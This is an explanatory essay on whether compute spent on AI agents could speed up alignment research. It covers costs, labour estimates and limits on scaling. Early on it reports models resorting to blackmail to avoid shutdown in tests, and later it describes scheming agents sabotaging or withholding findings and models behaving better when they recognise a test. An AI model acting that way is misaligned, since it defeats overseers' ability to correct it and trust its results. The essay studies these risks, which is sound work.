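# Automated alignment research: could compute buy progress on aligning AI?

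## The claim that compute could buy progress on alignment

Automated alignment research uses AI systems to work out how to make AI systems trustworthy. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. It concerns a system's aims, so an aligned system can still be too weak for its job or do harm. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that a system running a huge phishing campaign for a scammer would be aligned with the scammer. Alignment research tries to make systems aligned and to find out whether they are.

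Few people do alignment research, and nobody has a method for aligning systems much more capable than humans. If AI systems could do the research, anyone with enough compute (computing capacity) could run as many researchers as their chips allowed. Money could then buy understanding much more directly than it does today.

### What alignment research consumes

In 2025, for example, many new models resorted to blackmail when threatened with being switched off in a test scenario. Researchers call this kind of harmful behaviour by a model acting on its own agentic misalignment. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, describes the fix in the essay *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). His colleagues wrote example conversations for the model to imitate, created practice tasks, and generated extra data for the component that grades answers during training.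 The behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

Anthropic relies mainly on automated audits to judge how aligned a model is overall. An AI agent tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under study by inventing a situation, such as an imminent shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming someone. A separate model then grades the transcript. Leike calls this measure very imperfect, though the best he has. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Leike's team estimated that this accounts for little of the improvement, but the estimate comes from Anthropic and covers only its own models.

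The repair took research labour, experiment compute and time. Research labour is the thinking and coding that researchers do, whether human or AI. Here it meant inventing the scenarios, deciding what counted as misbehaviour, writing the training data and reading the transcripts. Retraining the model and auditing it again took experiment compute, the chips that train and test the models under study. Four months passed between Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and its release of Sonnet 4.5. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists the same resources: time, compute and human labour.

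Stopping the blackmail was empirical alignment research, which means designing and running experiments towards a given goal or measure. It was also close to a scored task, one that an automatic test can grade. Conceptual alignment research is the work of deciding what to aim for, how to measure it and why a method should work. No test can settle conceptual questions such as whether a near-zero rate of blackmail in 2025 is good evidence about a far more able model. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call such tasks hard to supervise because they have no clear criterion of success and human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

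Which of the three inputs is scarcest decides what money can do. Economists speak of a binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output, so that adding more of the others helps little. Take an imaginary laboratory in which each researcher can design and interpret one experiment a week, and each experiment occupies 100 chips for that week. With R researchers and C chips, the weekly output is the smaller of two numbers:

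experiments per week = min(R, C/100)

If each experiment needs one researcher and 100 chips, a laboratory with ten researchers and 500 chips can run five experiments. Doubling the chips to 1,000 doubles the output, but then all ten researchers are busy, and another 12,000 chips add nothing because nobody is free to decide what to run on them. In real laboratories, a researcher with spare chips can run bigger experiments or several at once, but each extra chip still adds less than the one before.

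Alignment is widely said to be short of researchers, like the laboratory with 13,000 chips. Transformer estimates that there were about 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk in 2018, when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 by 2025, still a small part of AI research. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that funding and online discussion make the field look larger than it is. Carlsmith describes human researchers as slow and scarce, and adds that a young field has few examples of good work to learn from and few experts who can recognise it.

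Headcounts are not evidence that chips are plentiful, however, and much of the case for a shortage of ideas rests on researchers' own testimony. The best testimony is from Leike, who reports that Anthropic, which has a great deal of compute, spent a good part of 2025 trying to train models on hard tasks without clear criteria, made little progress, and does not really know why. More chips would not obviously help a team in that position. A rich project can't quickly solve the problem by hiring, either. Experienced alignment researchers mostly come from other alignment teams, which lose what the project gains, and recruits from the rest of machine learning bring skill but not the missing idea.

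### How chips could become researchers

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human help. Because it is software, anyone who can run one copy can run more by adding chips. If each agent in the imaginary laboratory needs 20 chips, an extra experiment uses 120 chips, 20 for the agent and 100 for the experiment itself. The 12,000 idle chips then support 100 more experiments a week, raising output from 10 to 110. Compute is again the limit, and a project with twice the chips gets roughly twice the research.

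The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic assumes that a hundred agents can find a hundred experiments worth running. Some experiments from 2026 make that assumption more plausible. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two human researchers on one alignment problem with a numerical score. Their best method also beat the human one on held-out tests, which the researcher never sees while developing a method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents reduced ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Both teams caution that their results may not carry over to research without such a measure.

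Anthropic's researchers also suggest that the constraint could move to evaluation instead of disappearing, because agents that try ideas in bulk may make up for poor judgement about which ideas are worth trying. Suppose the ten humans in the imaginary laboratory can properly check 30 results a week. The formula then needs a third term for checking capacity, since 80 of the 110 experiments would go unchecked, and buying more chips would only increase that number.

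The idea is circular because people would have to trust an AI system before it had helped them learn how to make AI systems trustworthy. The worst case is scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. A scheming system could sabotage its own findings or withhold good ones. Advocates answer with a bootstrapping plan, which Bowkis and colleagues set out as a sequence of agents. People first become confident that an early agent, Agent 0, is not scheming. Agent 0 and its human colleagues then study Agent 1 and combine many pieces of evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is safe to use. If that probability is high enough, Agent 1 joins the workforce that assesses Agent 2, and so on, with humans delegating more at each stage.

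Carlsmith argues that we should expect this route to be easier than the direct one. An AI researcher at the level of the best human experts should be no harder to align than a superintelligence, an AI system far smarter than any person. So if humans could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build the aligned researcher, and would then have its help with the rest. Even if they could not, they might still manage to align the researcher, which would then carry the work further. The argument does not show that either route would succeed. It also requires the steps between successive agents to be small enough for each agent's research to cover the next step, and much of the disagreement is about this requirement.

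### The Superalignment team

The idea first became prominent on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Leike, then at OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) notes that existing training methods depend on people supervising the model, and that people cannot reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are. Leike and Sutskever therefore proposed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up the effort and align stronger systems step by step.

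Getting to the first such researcher involved three pieces of work:

- a training signal for tasks that people find hard to judge, with AI systems helping to evaluate other AI systems, and a study of how models extend what they learn to tasks nobody can supervise
- automated searches for bad behaviour, and for warning signs inside the model
- a test of the whole procedure, in which the team would train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its methods caught them

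In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said the team had given itself four years, until mid-2027, and that he wanted to hire machine learning researchers who had done little alignment work before. OpenAI was to contribute 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, spread over the four years. So under this plan, people were the scarce input at the start and compute was the decisive one later. The standard of success was also demanding, because solving the problem included convincing the wider research community, with evidence, that the team had solved it.

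The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024), a Fortune investigation, drew on half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although the team's total never came close to 20 percent. One said nobody had ever explained how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant a fifth of the compute every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

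Kahn's sources were anonymous, OpenAI did not answer his questions, and one source disagreed with the others about when the trouble started. But Leike wrote publicly on leaving that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which fits their account. OpenAI described the team's end more mildly, saying it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. By August, Fortune (2024) could name eight more researchers who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman.

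None of this tested the plan, since OpenAI closed the team before it had an automated researcher to scale up. It does complicate the usual view that alignment is short of people. The team had about 25 people with ideas they couldn't try because they lacked chips, even though OpenAI had one of the largest supplies of compute in the world. A field can be short of people while a team within it is short of compute, if that team has to compete with products for every allocation. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing to win those arguments. A company that wants to use compute to make progress on alignment therefore has to make sure its alignment researchers get that compute, even if it already owns enough.

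### Who believes it now

Leike kept the idea after moving to Anthropic. In January 2026 he wrote that the automated alignment researcher is "in sight", and that the goal is to build a model as good as humans at alignment research and more trustworthy at it, which could then work on aligning superintelligence. By his account, Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. This is some evidence that compute can substitute for labour, but it comes from a handful of managers guessing at the value of assistants, and it doesn't measure research done by AI alone.

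Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, agree that automation is a leading proposal but doubt that it is safe as it stands. They argue that even agents with no hidden goals would make errors that human reviewers are badly placed to catch, so a project could produce an overall safety assessment that is persuasive but badly wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that spent most of its more than twenty years on alignment, raised a different concern in 2024. It announced that alignment research, including its own, had gone too slowly and was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and it turned to policy.

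### Why a joint project enters the picture

MIRI's complaint is about time, which competing developers find hard to give each other. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI labour speeds up capability research, which makes AI systems more able. In the other, it speeds up the work of keeping them safe. He most fears a world in which fast AI labour drives capability research while safety work is still limited by a small number of humans. A company that shifts chips from capabilities to alignment slows its own capability loop but not its rivals', so it has an incentive to shift few.

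A joint project is a single frontier AI effort that several companies or states run or govern together. It is of interest here because its members could agree to spend half their chips on alignment for a year without losing ground to one another, though rivals outside the project could still gain ground on them. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks effort of this general kind matters a great deal. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he puts existential risk from misalignment at 7 percent if there is political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. This is one expert's judgement, and it concerns coordination broadly rather than any particular project.

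Pooling chips would not by itself cure a shortage of ideas. A joint project with only human researchers would soon be in the position of the laboratory with 13,000 chips, and this is why the case for buying alignment leans so heavily on automation. For such a purchase to work, four conversions have to succeed, and a failure at any of them wastes most of what the others achieve:

1. Chips to labour. The project must be able to run many capable AI researchers and still have enough experiment compute for the work they propose.
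2. Labour to results. The extra researchers must produce findings that matter for alignment, including on questions without a score, and must not merely repeat one another.
3. Results to trusted knowledge. People must be able to tell sound findings from plausible mistakes and from sabotage, and to combine them into a safety assessment that deserves belief.
4. Trusted knowledge before dangerous capability. All of this must happen before AI systems gain the ability to cause a catastrophe or escape human control if they are misaligned or misused. The same chips and much the same agents can do capability research, so every gain in research speed can also bring that moment closer.

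## How much research labour a stock of chips can run

Chips become research labour by producing text. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. An AI agent does all its work by reading and writing tokens, whether it is planning an experiment or starting a training run, so a given stock of chips can supply a certain number of tokens per second. To turn tokens into people we need an exchange rate: how many tokens do as much for research as one second of a human researcher's work. Dividing the supply by this rate gives the number of researcher-equivalents that the chips can run:

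researcher-equivalents = tokens per second ÷ tokens per researcher-second

At 100 tokens per researcher-second, chips that produce 1 million tokens a second do the work of 10,000 researchers.

The formula counts work done in sequence and work done in parallel the same way. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single copy of a model has a maximum speed, its serial speed. A project with more chips than one copy can use has to run more copies. Fifty copies can try fifty training methods at once, but they can't speed up fifty steps that each need the result of the last. In 2023, models wrote 10 to 100 tokens a second, already faster than people work, according to Lukas Finnveden's *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023).

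### Finnveden's cautious coalition

Finnveden, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, used this kind of calculation in 2023 to estimate how much alignment research a careful coalition of developers could do with a short lead. In his example, the coalition is some months ahead of its rivals. It keeps the lead as long as it leaks no technology and moves as fast as its rivals will when they reach the same point. When the next advance would carry a significant risk of an AI takeover, the coalition stops advancing capability and uses all its compute for alignment research until its rivals catch up.

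Finnveden estimated that the coalition's chips could produce about 20 million tokens a second. He assumed that 100 tokens match one second of a researcher's work, which gives 200,000 researcher-equivalents. He then divided this capacity into teams of ten copies, each copy writing 50 tokens a second, so a team does five seconds of research work every second. Since people work about a third of the day and chips run continuously, each team does 15 months of human work in a calendar month.

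Finnveden calculates a total of 15,000 researchers working for 15 months for each month of lead, but his own assumptions support about 40,000 such teams (20 million tokens divided by 500 per team). He seems to have allowed for the human working day when he calculated the speed but not when he counted the people. His figure is therefore too low by a factor of nearly three, a small error compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

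The 20 million figure is based on the compute used for training. Finnveden imagined developers training a model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. He assumed they would follow the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that a given amount of training compute produces the best model with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). The model would then have about 11 trillion parameters.

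The usual approximations are that training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes 2. A model with N parameters therefore needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations to train and 2N operations to write one token. If training lasted T seconds, the same chips can afterwards produce

tokens per second = (120N² ÷ T) ÷ 2N = 60N ÷ T

With 11 trillion parameters and a year of training, the formula gives about 21 million. It also implies that developers who spend more on training can run more copies, although each copy costs more to run. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size N grows with the square root of training compute, so a thousand times the compute gives a model 32 times larger. Finishing training in four months instead of twelve triples the result. Finnveden therefore put the labour force in that case at about 100 times the original, or 1.5 million researchers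 working for 15 months.

The exchange rate, meaning the number of tokens that matches one researcher-second of work, needs evidence most. Finnveden admitted that he had more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens, and the estimate of research labour is inversely proportional to it. At 1,000 tokens per researcher-second the coalition has 20,000 researcher-equivalents, and at 10,000 it has 2,000. The rate also varies by task, because AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others, and no number of tokens matches a researcher-second on a task the model can't do at all. Finnveden thought it might be more realistic to assume that AI systems automate research one task at a time.

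His essay also concludes that, because the world could produce far more tokens per second than it has AI researchers, AI systems would start to contribute more than humans while an average token was still worth much less than a second of human thought. Agents would make many mediocre attempts, splitting up problems, writing hundreds of candidate solutions and picking one. He saw this as an advantage for safety, since people can follow small steps more easily than large leaps.

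The example also assumes the coalition uses its whole cluster to run researchers, leaving no chips for experiments. In the previous section's imaginary laboratory, each agent used 20 chips and its experiment used 100. At that ratio, only a sixth of the cluster would run researchers, and their number would fall from 200,000 to about 33,000.

Finnveden listed other ways the plan could go wrong. If the methods that keep the AI researchers in line depend on human supervisors, the number and speed of those supervisors may limit the research. A thief who copied the coalition's models would wipe out its lead at once. Holding a model back from sale would also forgo revenue that the coalition may need for training. That lost revenue has probably grown. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them (*Our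 latest work*). It also reported that month that the leading labs did not yet use most of the world's AI compute. A coalition with a quarter of all AI chips would thus have to be very large, and it would be giving up sales to use its tokens for alignment research.

### What an agent-hour cost in 2026

Finnveden had to guess the value of a token. The two Anthropic studies in the previous section allow a more direct approach, because they report what it cost to have AI agents do alignment research for an hour.

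*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports that the nine copies of Claude worked for a total of 800 hours over five days, at a cost of roughly $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour. This covers the agents' tokens and the training of the models they studied, but not the work of the people involved. They spent seven days tuning earlier methods for comparison, built three sets of test data, removed patterns that the agents could have exploited, and gave each agent a different starting direction.

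The experiments were also designed to be cheap. The two models studied were tiny by current standards, at 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, so each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. Agents that experimented on a frontier model would cost far more per hour, even if their own inference cost the same.

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gives a much lower figure of about $4 an hour for an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, compared with the $150 an hour that the team paid human researchers. The $4 covers only inference (running the agent itself), at the price Anthropic charges outside customers. Each method an agent tried also used an H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, for about half an hour of training and some time for evaluation. The $4 may also leave out the cost of the other models that surveyed the literature, checked the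 code before each run and searched the records for cheating.

The extra chip time probably added little to the cost. Each team of five agents had up to 48 hours, or 240 agent-hours, and scored roughly 150 methods, which means about 75 chip-hours of training. If an H200 rented for $3 an hour (an invented price), training would add about $1 to each agent-hour. The April agents ran heavier experiments, and one of their best methods trained 16 versions of the model and combined their answers. These heavier experiments may explain much of the gap between $22 and $4, so the two figures aren't evidence that agents became five times cheaper between April and August.

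Per hour, the August agents cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the human researchers. The gap per project was smaller. A team of five agents running for the full 48 hours used about $960 of inference and tested 150 methods, while a researcher who took all eight permitted hours to write up one untested idea cost $1,200. The agents' advantage was the number of methods they could test for the money. The study does not establish that an hour of their work is as good as an hour of a researcher's.

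The table shows how much $1 billion would buy at each price. Each figure is $1 billion divided by the price, which assumes that the price stays the same however much a project buys.

| Price of one hour | Hours for $1 billion | Working years of 2,000 hours | Workers running non-stop for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22.50: April agents, with their experiments | 44 million | 22,000 | 5,100 |
| $4: August agents, inference only | 250 million | 125,000 | 28,500 |
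| $150: human researchers | 6.7 million | 3,300 | does not apply |

The row for humans comes to 3,300 researchers for a year, but Transformer puts the field at about 600 people, so nobody could hire that many. The number of agents isn't limited in this way, which is why Wen and colleagues suggest that a project could in principle compress months of human research into hours by running thousands of them in parallel. The speedup is limited, though, because some steps can't be shared out. Split among 800 agents, the 800 hours of work in their own experiment would take one hour, and a single fine-tuning run could last longer than that.

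A large buyer would probably pay different prices from those in the table. A lab that owns its chips pays less than its customers do, but buying 250 million agent-hours when tokens are already scarce might push the price up. A project that studied large models would also spend most of its money on experiments. The April figure is the safer guide because it includes some spending on experiments.

### Why an agent-hour is not a researcher-hour

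Agents and people spend their hours differently. The August agents had at most 1.6 hours for each method they scored, and training took half an hour of that. An agent writes few tokens while it waits for a training run, which is one reason that running it for an hour takes little compute. People wait for experiments too, but they usually use the time to think about something else.

The quality of an agent's work also depends on who is using it. Anthropic's economic research on people who use its coding agent found that the more a worker understands the subject, the better the agent's work. If alignment research follows the same pattern, a project short of experts would get less from each agent-hour than one with enough of them. The August study is some evidence against this, since its agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea, but it covered only failures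 that could be scored.

Reliability over long tasks also matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed hired programmers on a set of software problems. One of these, speeding up a financial testing tool, took people about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR uses these times to estimate the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-2 it was about two seconds, and for GPT-5, released in 2025, about three hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, it was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

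Sixteen hours is two working days, long enough for a useful piece of research, but an agent that fails half the time is hard to rely on. If a project has five such pieces, each building on the one before and each with an independent 50 percent chance of success, all five will succeed on the first attempt in only one project in 32 on average. If somebody can tell after each piece whether it worked, the agent can retry until it does, and the project takes ten attempts on average instead of five. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for unreliability, but only where failures can be detected. Many alignment questions lack the kind of test that usually reveals failures in software.

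Human supervision is the other missing cost, and the best evidence on it comes from inside the labs. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Claude "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close human direction, and it "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and it either collaborated or led in more than 90 percent. This implies that people were still closely directing Claude in roughly two-thirds of the work. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The index is Anthropic's measurement of itself, based on its own records, including Slack messages.

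Even light supervision makes an agent-hour much more expensive. Suppose each agent-hour needs six minutes of a researcher's attention. At $150 an hour, that costs $15, nearly four times the $4 spent on inference. A budget of $1 billion would then buy about 53 million agent-hours instead of 250 million, and it would need about 2,600 full-time supervisors, more than four times the number of people in the field. The six-minute figure is invented, but The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

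A project could reduce its need for human supervisors by having AI systems supervise one another, if it trusted them to do so. Otherwise, the number of supervisors limits how many agents it can use, however many its chips can run. Even the labour it can supervise translates only partly into progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labour working five times as fast would only double the overall pace of AI development.

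### The agents already at work

Anthropic already runs about as many agents as the billion-dollar budget would pay for. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint. That count leaves out other platforms, though Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) gives "over 30,000" as the figure for the company. At $4 an hour, running 30,000 agents all year would cost an outside customer about $1 billion in inference. Anthropic presumably pays less, and its agents may use more or fewer tokens than the August researchers did.

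The company can run so many agents because it has automated most of the monitoring. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026), every action passes through an automatic monitor before the agent carries it out. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and sends about 50 of them to people. Thirty thousand agents work about 5 million hours a week, so a person looks at roughly one case for every 100,000 agent-hours. These checks look for dangerous behaviour, so a transcript that passes them may still contain bad research.

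Most of these agents work on making AI more capable. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the part that AI systems drove. If the agents shared that part evenly, 12 percent of 30,000 would be 3,600 agents on safety, six times the number of people in the field. For the reasons above, those agents are not equivalent to 3,600 researchers, and safety work includes more than alignment research. Anthropic also cautions, according to Raj, that compute is an imperfect measure of effort on safety, since safety research can take a lot of time without needing as many chips as training a frontier model.

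In a pause like Finnveden's, if Anthropic stopped advancing capability and gave all its research compute to safety, safety's share of that compute would rise about 17-fold from its current 6 percent, even without taking any chips away from customers.

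## Why more AI researchers may not bring proportionally more progress

Safety research at Anthropic would probably not go 17 times as fast with 17 times its present compute. Extra AI agents need chips for their experiments and people to check their findings, and some work has to wait for the results of other work. The speedup depends on how well extra agents can make up for a shortage of the other things research needs.

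### A formula for inputs that need each other

In the imaginary laboratory, chips could not replace a missing researcher at all. Real research is more flexible. A team short of chips can think harder about which experiment to run, and a team with plenty can try several ideas without thinking long about any of them. Economists describe this partial replacement with the constant elasticity of substitution production function:

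Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

Y is the pace of progress, L is research labour and K is experiment compute, each as a multiple of today's level, so L = K = 1 gives Y = 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts compared with compute. The parameter r, which cannot exceed 1, sets how easily one input replaces the other. At r = 1 they are interchangeable. When r is negative, both are necessary, so if K stays fixed, Y approaches a ceiling however large L becomes. A very large negative r matches the laboratory in which neither input could replace the other.

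Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the formula to examine how far AI could speed up its own improvement without more hardware. The essay, which its author calls a rough research note, is about capability research. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of r for alignment research, so applying the formula to alignment is only an illustration.

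If a = 0.5 and r = −0.2, a project with ten times the labour and the same experiment compute makes about 2.8 times the progress. Ten to the power −0.2 is about 0.63, its average with 1 (the compute term) is 0.815, and raising that to the power 1/r, which is −5, gives 2.8. By the same steps, a hundred times the labour gives about 6 times the progress. As L grows further, L^r shrinks towards zero, so progress approaches a ceiling of 0.5 to the power −5, or 32 times the original. Reaching half of that ceiling takes about 14,000 times today's labour.

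The table repeats the calculation for other values of r, still with a = 0.5 and fixed compute.

| r | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The top four rows are close together at ten times the labour, so a project would learn little about r from its first wave of agents. They are further apart at a hundred times, which is already affordable. At the 2026 prices, $1 billion would buy roughly 40 to 200 times the labour of today's field, if an agent-hour were worth a researcher-hour.

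At r = −0.2, the ceiling on progress from adding labour alone is 32 times K, the experiment compute. Doubling K raises the ceiling from 32 to 64, and doubling both inputs doubles progress. In this sense, compute would become the binding constraint again after AI had supplied the labour. Today, in this example, 1 percent more of either input adds about half a percent to progress. With a hundred times the labour, 1 percent more labour would add less than 0.3 percent, and 1 percent more compute would add more than 0.7 percent.

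Running AI agents also takes compute. If a project had to give up half its experiment compute to get a hundred times the labour, progress would rise 3.6-fold instead of sixfold, and the ceiling on gains from adding labour would fall to 16-fold.

All these figures assume that a hundred agents do a hundred times the work of one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, allow for a parallelisation penalty by raising the formula's output to a power of at most 1. At a power of 0.5 (an invented value), the sixfold gain becomes 2.4-fold. The penalty could be heavy for copies of one model, which tend to have similar ideas. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI systems to be more correlated than research by people.

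Good ideas may also run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. They cite several prominent researchers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, who think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If alignment is similar, the first thousand agents might solve most of the easy problems and leave the next thousand with few they can solve.

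### What anyone knows about r

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour replaces compute in capability research, using data on the compute and staff of four AI labs from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, so the more easily a lab could replace people with chips, the more its ratio of compute to staff should have risen. Comparing that ratio with the relative price of compute and labour gives the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r).

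Their answer depends on how they measured compute. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which means an r of about 0.6 and no ceiling. But experiments tend to grow as the leading models grow, so they also counted near-frontier experiments, dividing a lab's research compute by the compute it used for training. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

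Both estimates are weak evidence. They come from 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess how much compute the labs spent on research. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

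*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and suggests better ways to measure. A lab could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Using AI labour instead of human labour would make this experiment cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. An alignment team could already run the AI version of the experiment on scored tasks like those Anthropic gave its agents, by varying the number of agents and the chips they share. That would give an r for scored tasks, but the value for conceptual research could be quite different.

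Without good measurements, people use estimates from other industries. Forethought gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economists' estimates, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI has used an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to roughly −0.4, or a ceiling of about 6. Forethought gives −0.2 to 0 as the probable range for capability research, for several reasons that don't all apply equally to alignment.

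Economists usually observe cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. Applying their estimates to a thousandfold increase is a huge extrapolation in any field of research. Their data also cover adding workers, but not making them smarter or faster. The median guess of eight surveyed AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best. There is no obvious reason for talent to matter less in alignment, where ideas are scarce.

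The essay also argues that experiments are the scarce input, and that they need less compute over time. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This helps alignment less, because researchers want to study the newest models, which keep growing.

Finally, capability researchers have many routes to a better model and need only one to work, so they can take whichever uses the fewest chips. Alignment researchers looking for a training method that removes a known failure can do the same. But an overall safety assessment has to cover every serious way the model might fail, so if even one part needs experiments that use many chips, those experiments delay the whole assessment.

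### Whether alignment experiments need large models

If results from small models carry over to large ones, compute limits research less. Whitfill and Wu calculate that a lab that can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of full size can do a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run.

Anthropic's agents worked on small models, but some of their results carried over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a shorter account of the August experiments, that the agents' best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. They describe human researcher time as the bottleneck in this kind of work. For failures that a benchmark can measure, it may be enough to develop a method on a small model and confirm it once on a large one.

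But a factor of 4.5 is small. The model Finnveden imagined would have been nearly 3,000 times bigger than the larger of the April models. Some failures may also appear only in highly capable models. A model that can't tell when researchers are testing it can't behave better during tests, so a small model may be no use for studying that problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes a recent case in which standard alignment tests failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Researchers developing better tests for such models have to use the models themselves.

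The length of training matters as well as the size of the model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* did not test whether the agents' improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Companies train their models this way, by rewarding successful attempts, and a long enough run could undo an earlier fix. Checking this would require repeating part of that training for each promising method, which takes far more compute than the half-hour runs the agents used.

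Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the most compute-intensive case. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an older Anthropic paper, looked for features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The Anthropic team believed it had found only a small fraction of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding them all would take much more compute than training the model had. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, a forum post, cites the paper as a counterexample to the claim that safety work isn't short of compute. Later methods may need less compute, and a safety assessment may not need every feature.

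So r and a probably differ between kinds of alignment research. Extra agents can help most with known failures that also occur in small models, while extra chips matter more for long training runs and interpretability. Conceptual work uses few chips, so the supply of compute for experiments should hardly limit it, but the work may be hard to divide among many agents.

### Work that has to happen in order

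Nate Soares of MIRI distinguishes parallel from serial research. Many people can study model behavior at the same time, and a large enough group might learn a lot about how an artificial mind thinks. Theoretical work is harder to divide, because nobody can develop an idea until someone has found the concepts it depends on. Soares doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without a researcher spending years rethinking the basic ideas. Some fields even had to train a new generation of researchers in a flawed framework before anyone saw past it. If alignment needs three rounds of that, he thinks five years is unlikely to be enough, however many people work on it.

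Soares gives a toy example in which alignment needs about 25 years of serial work and dangerous AI is 26 years away. Bringing dangerous AI two years closer would leave too little time for the serial work, even if doing so let the field complete all 900 researcher-years of its parallel work. He was answering people who justify capability research by saying it gives alignment researchers better models to study. The example also applies to automated research, because adding chips increases parallel work much more easily than it speeds up serial work.

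AI systems can think faster than people, but on Finnveden's figures the gain is small. A single copy working around the clock would do only about six weeks of human work in a month, so 25 years of strictly serial work would take nearly 17 years. This assumes that matching one second of a researcher's work takes 100 tokens. If 10 were enough, the same work would take 20 months. The size of the speedup therefore depends on how many tokens are needed, which nobody has measured.

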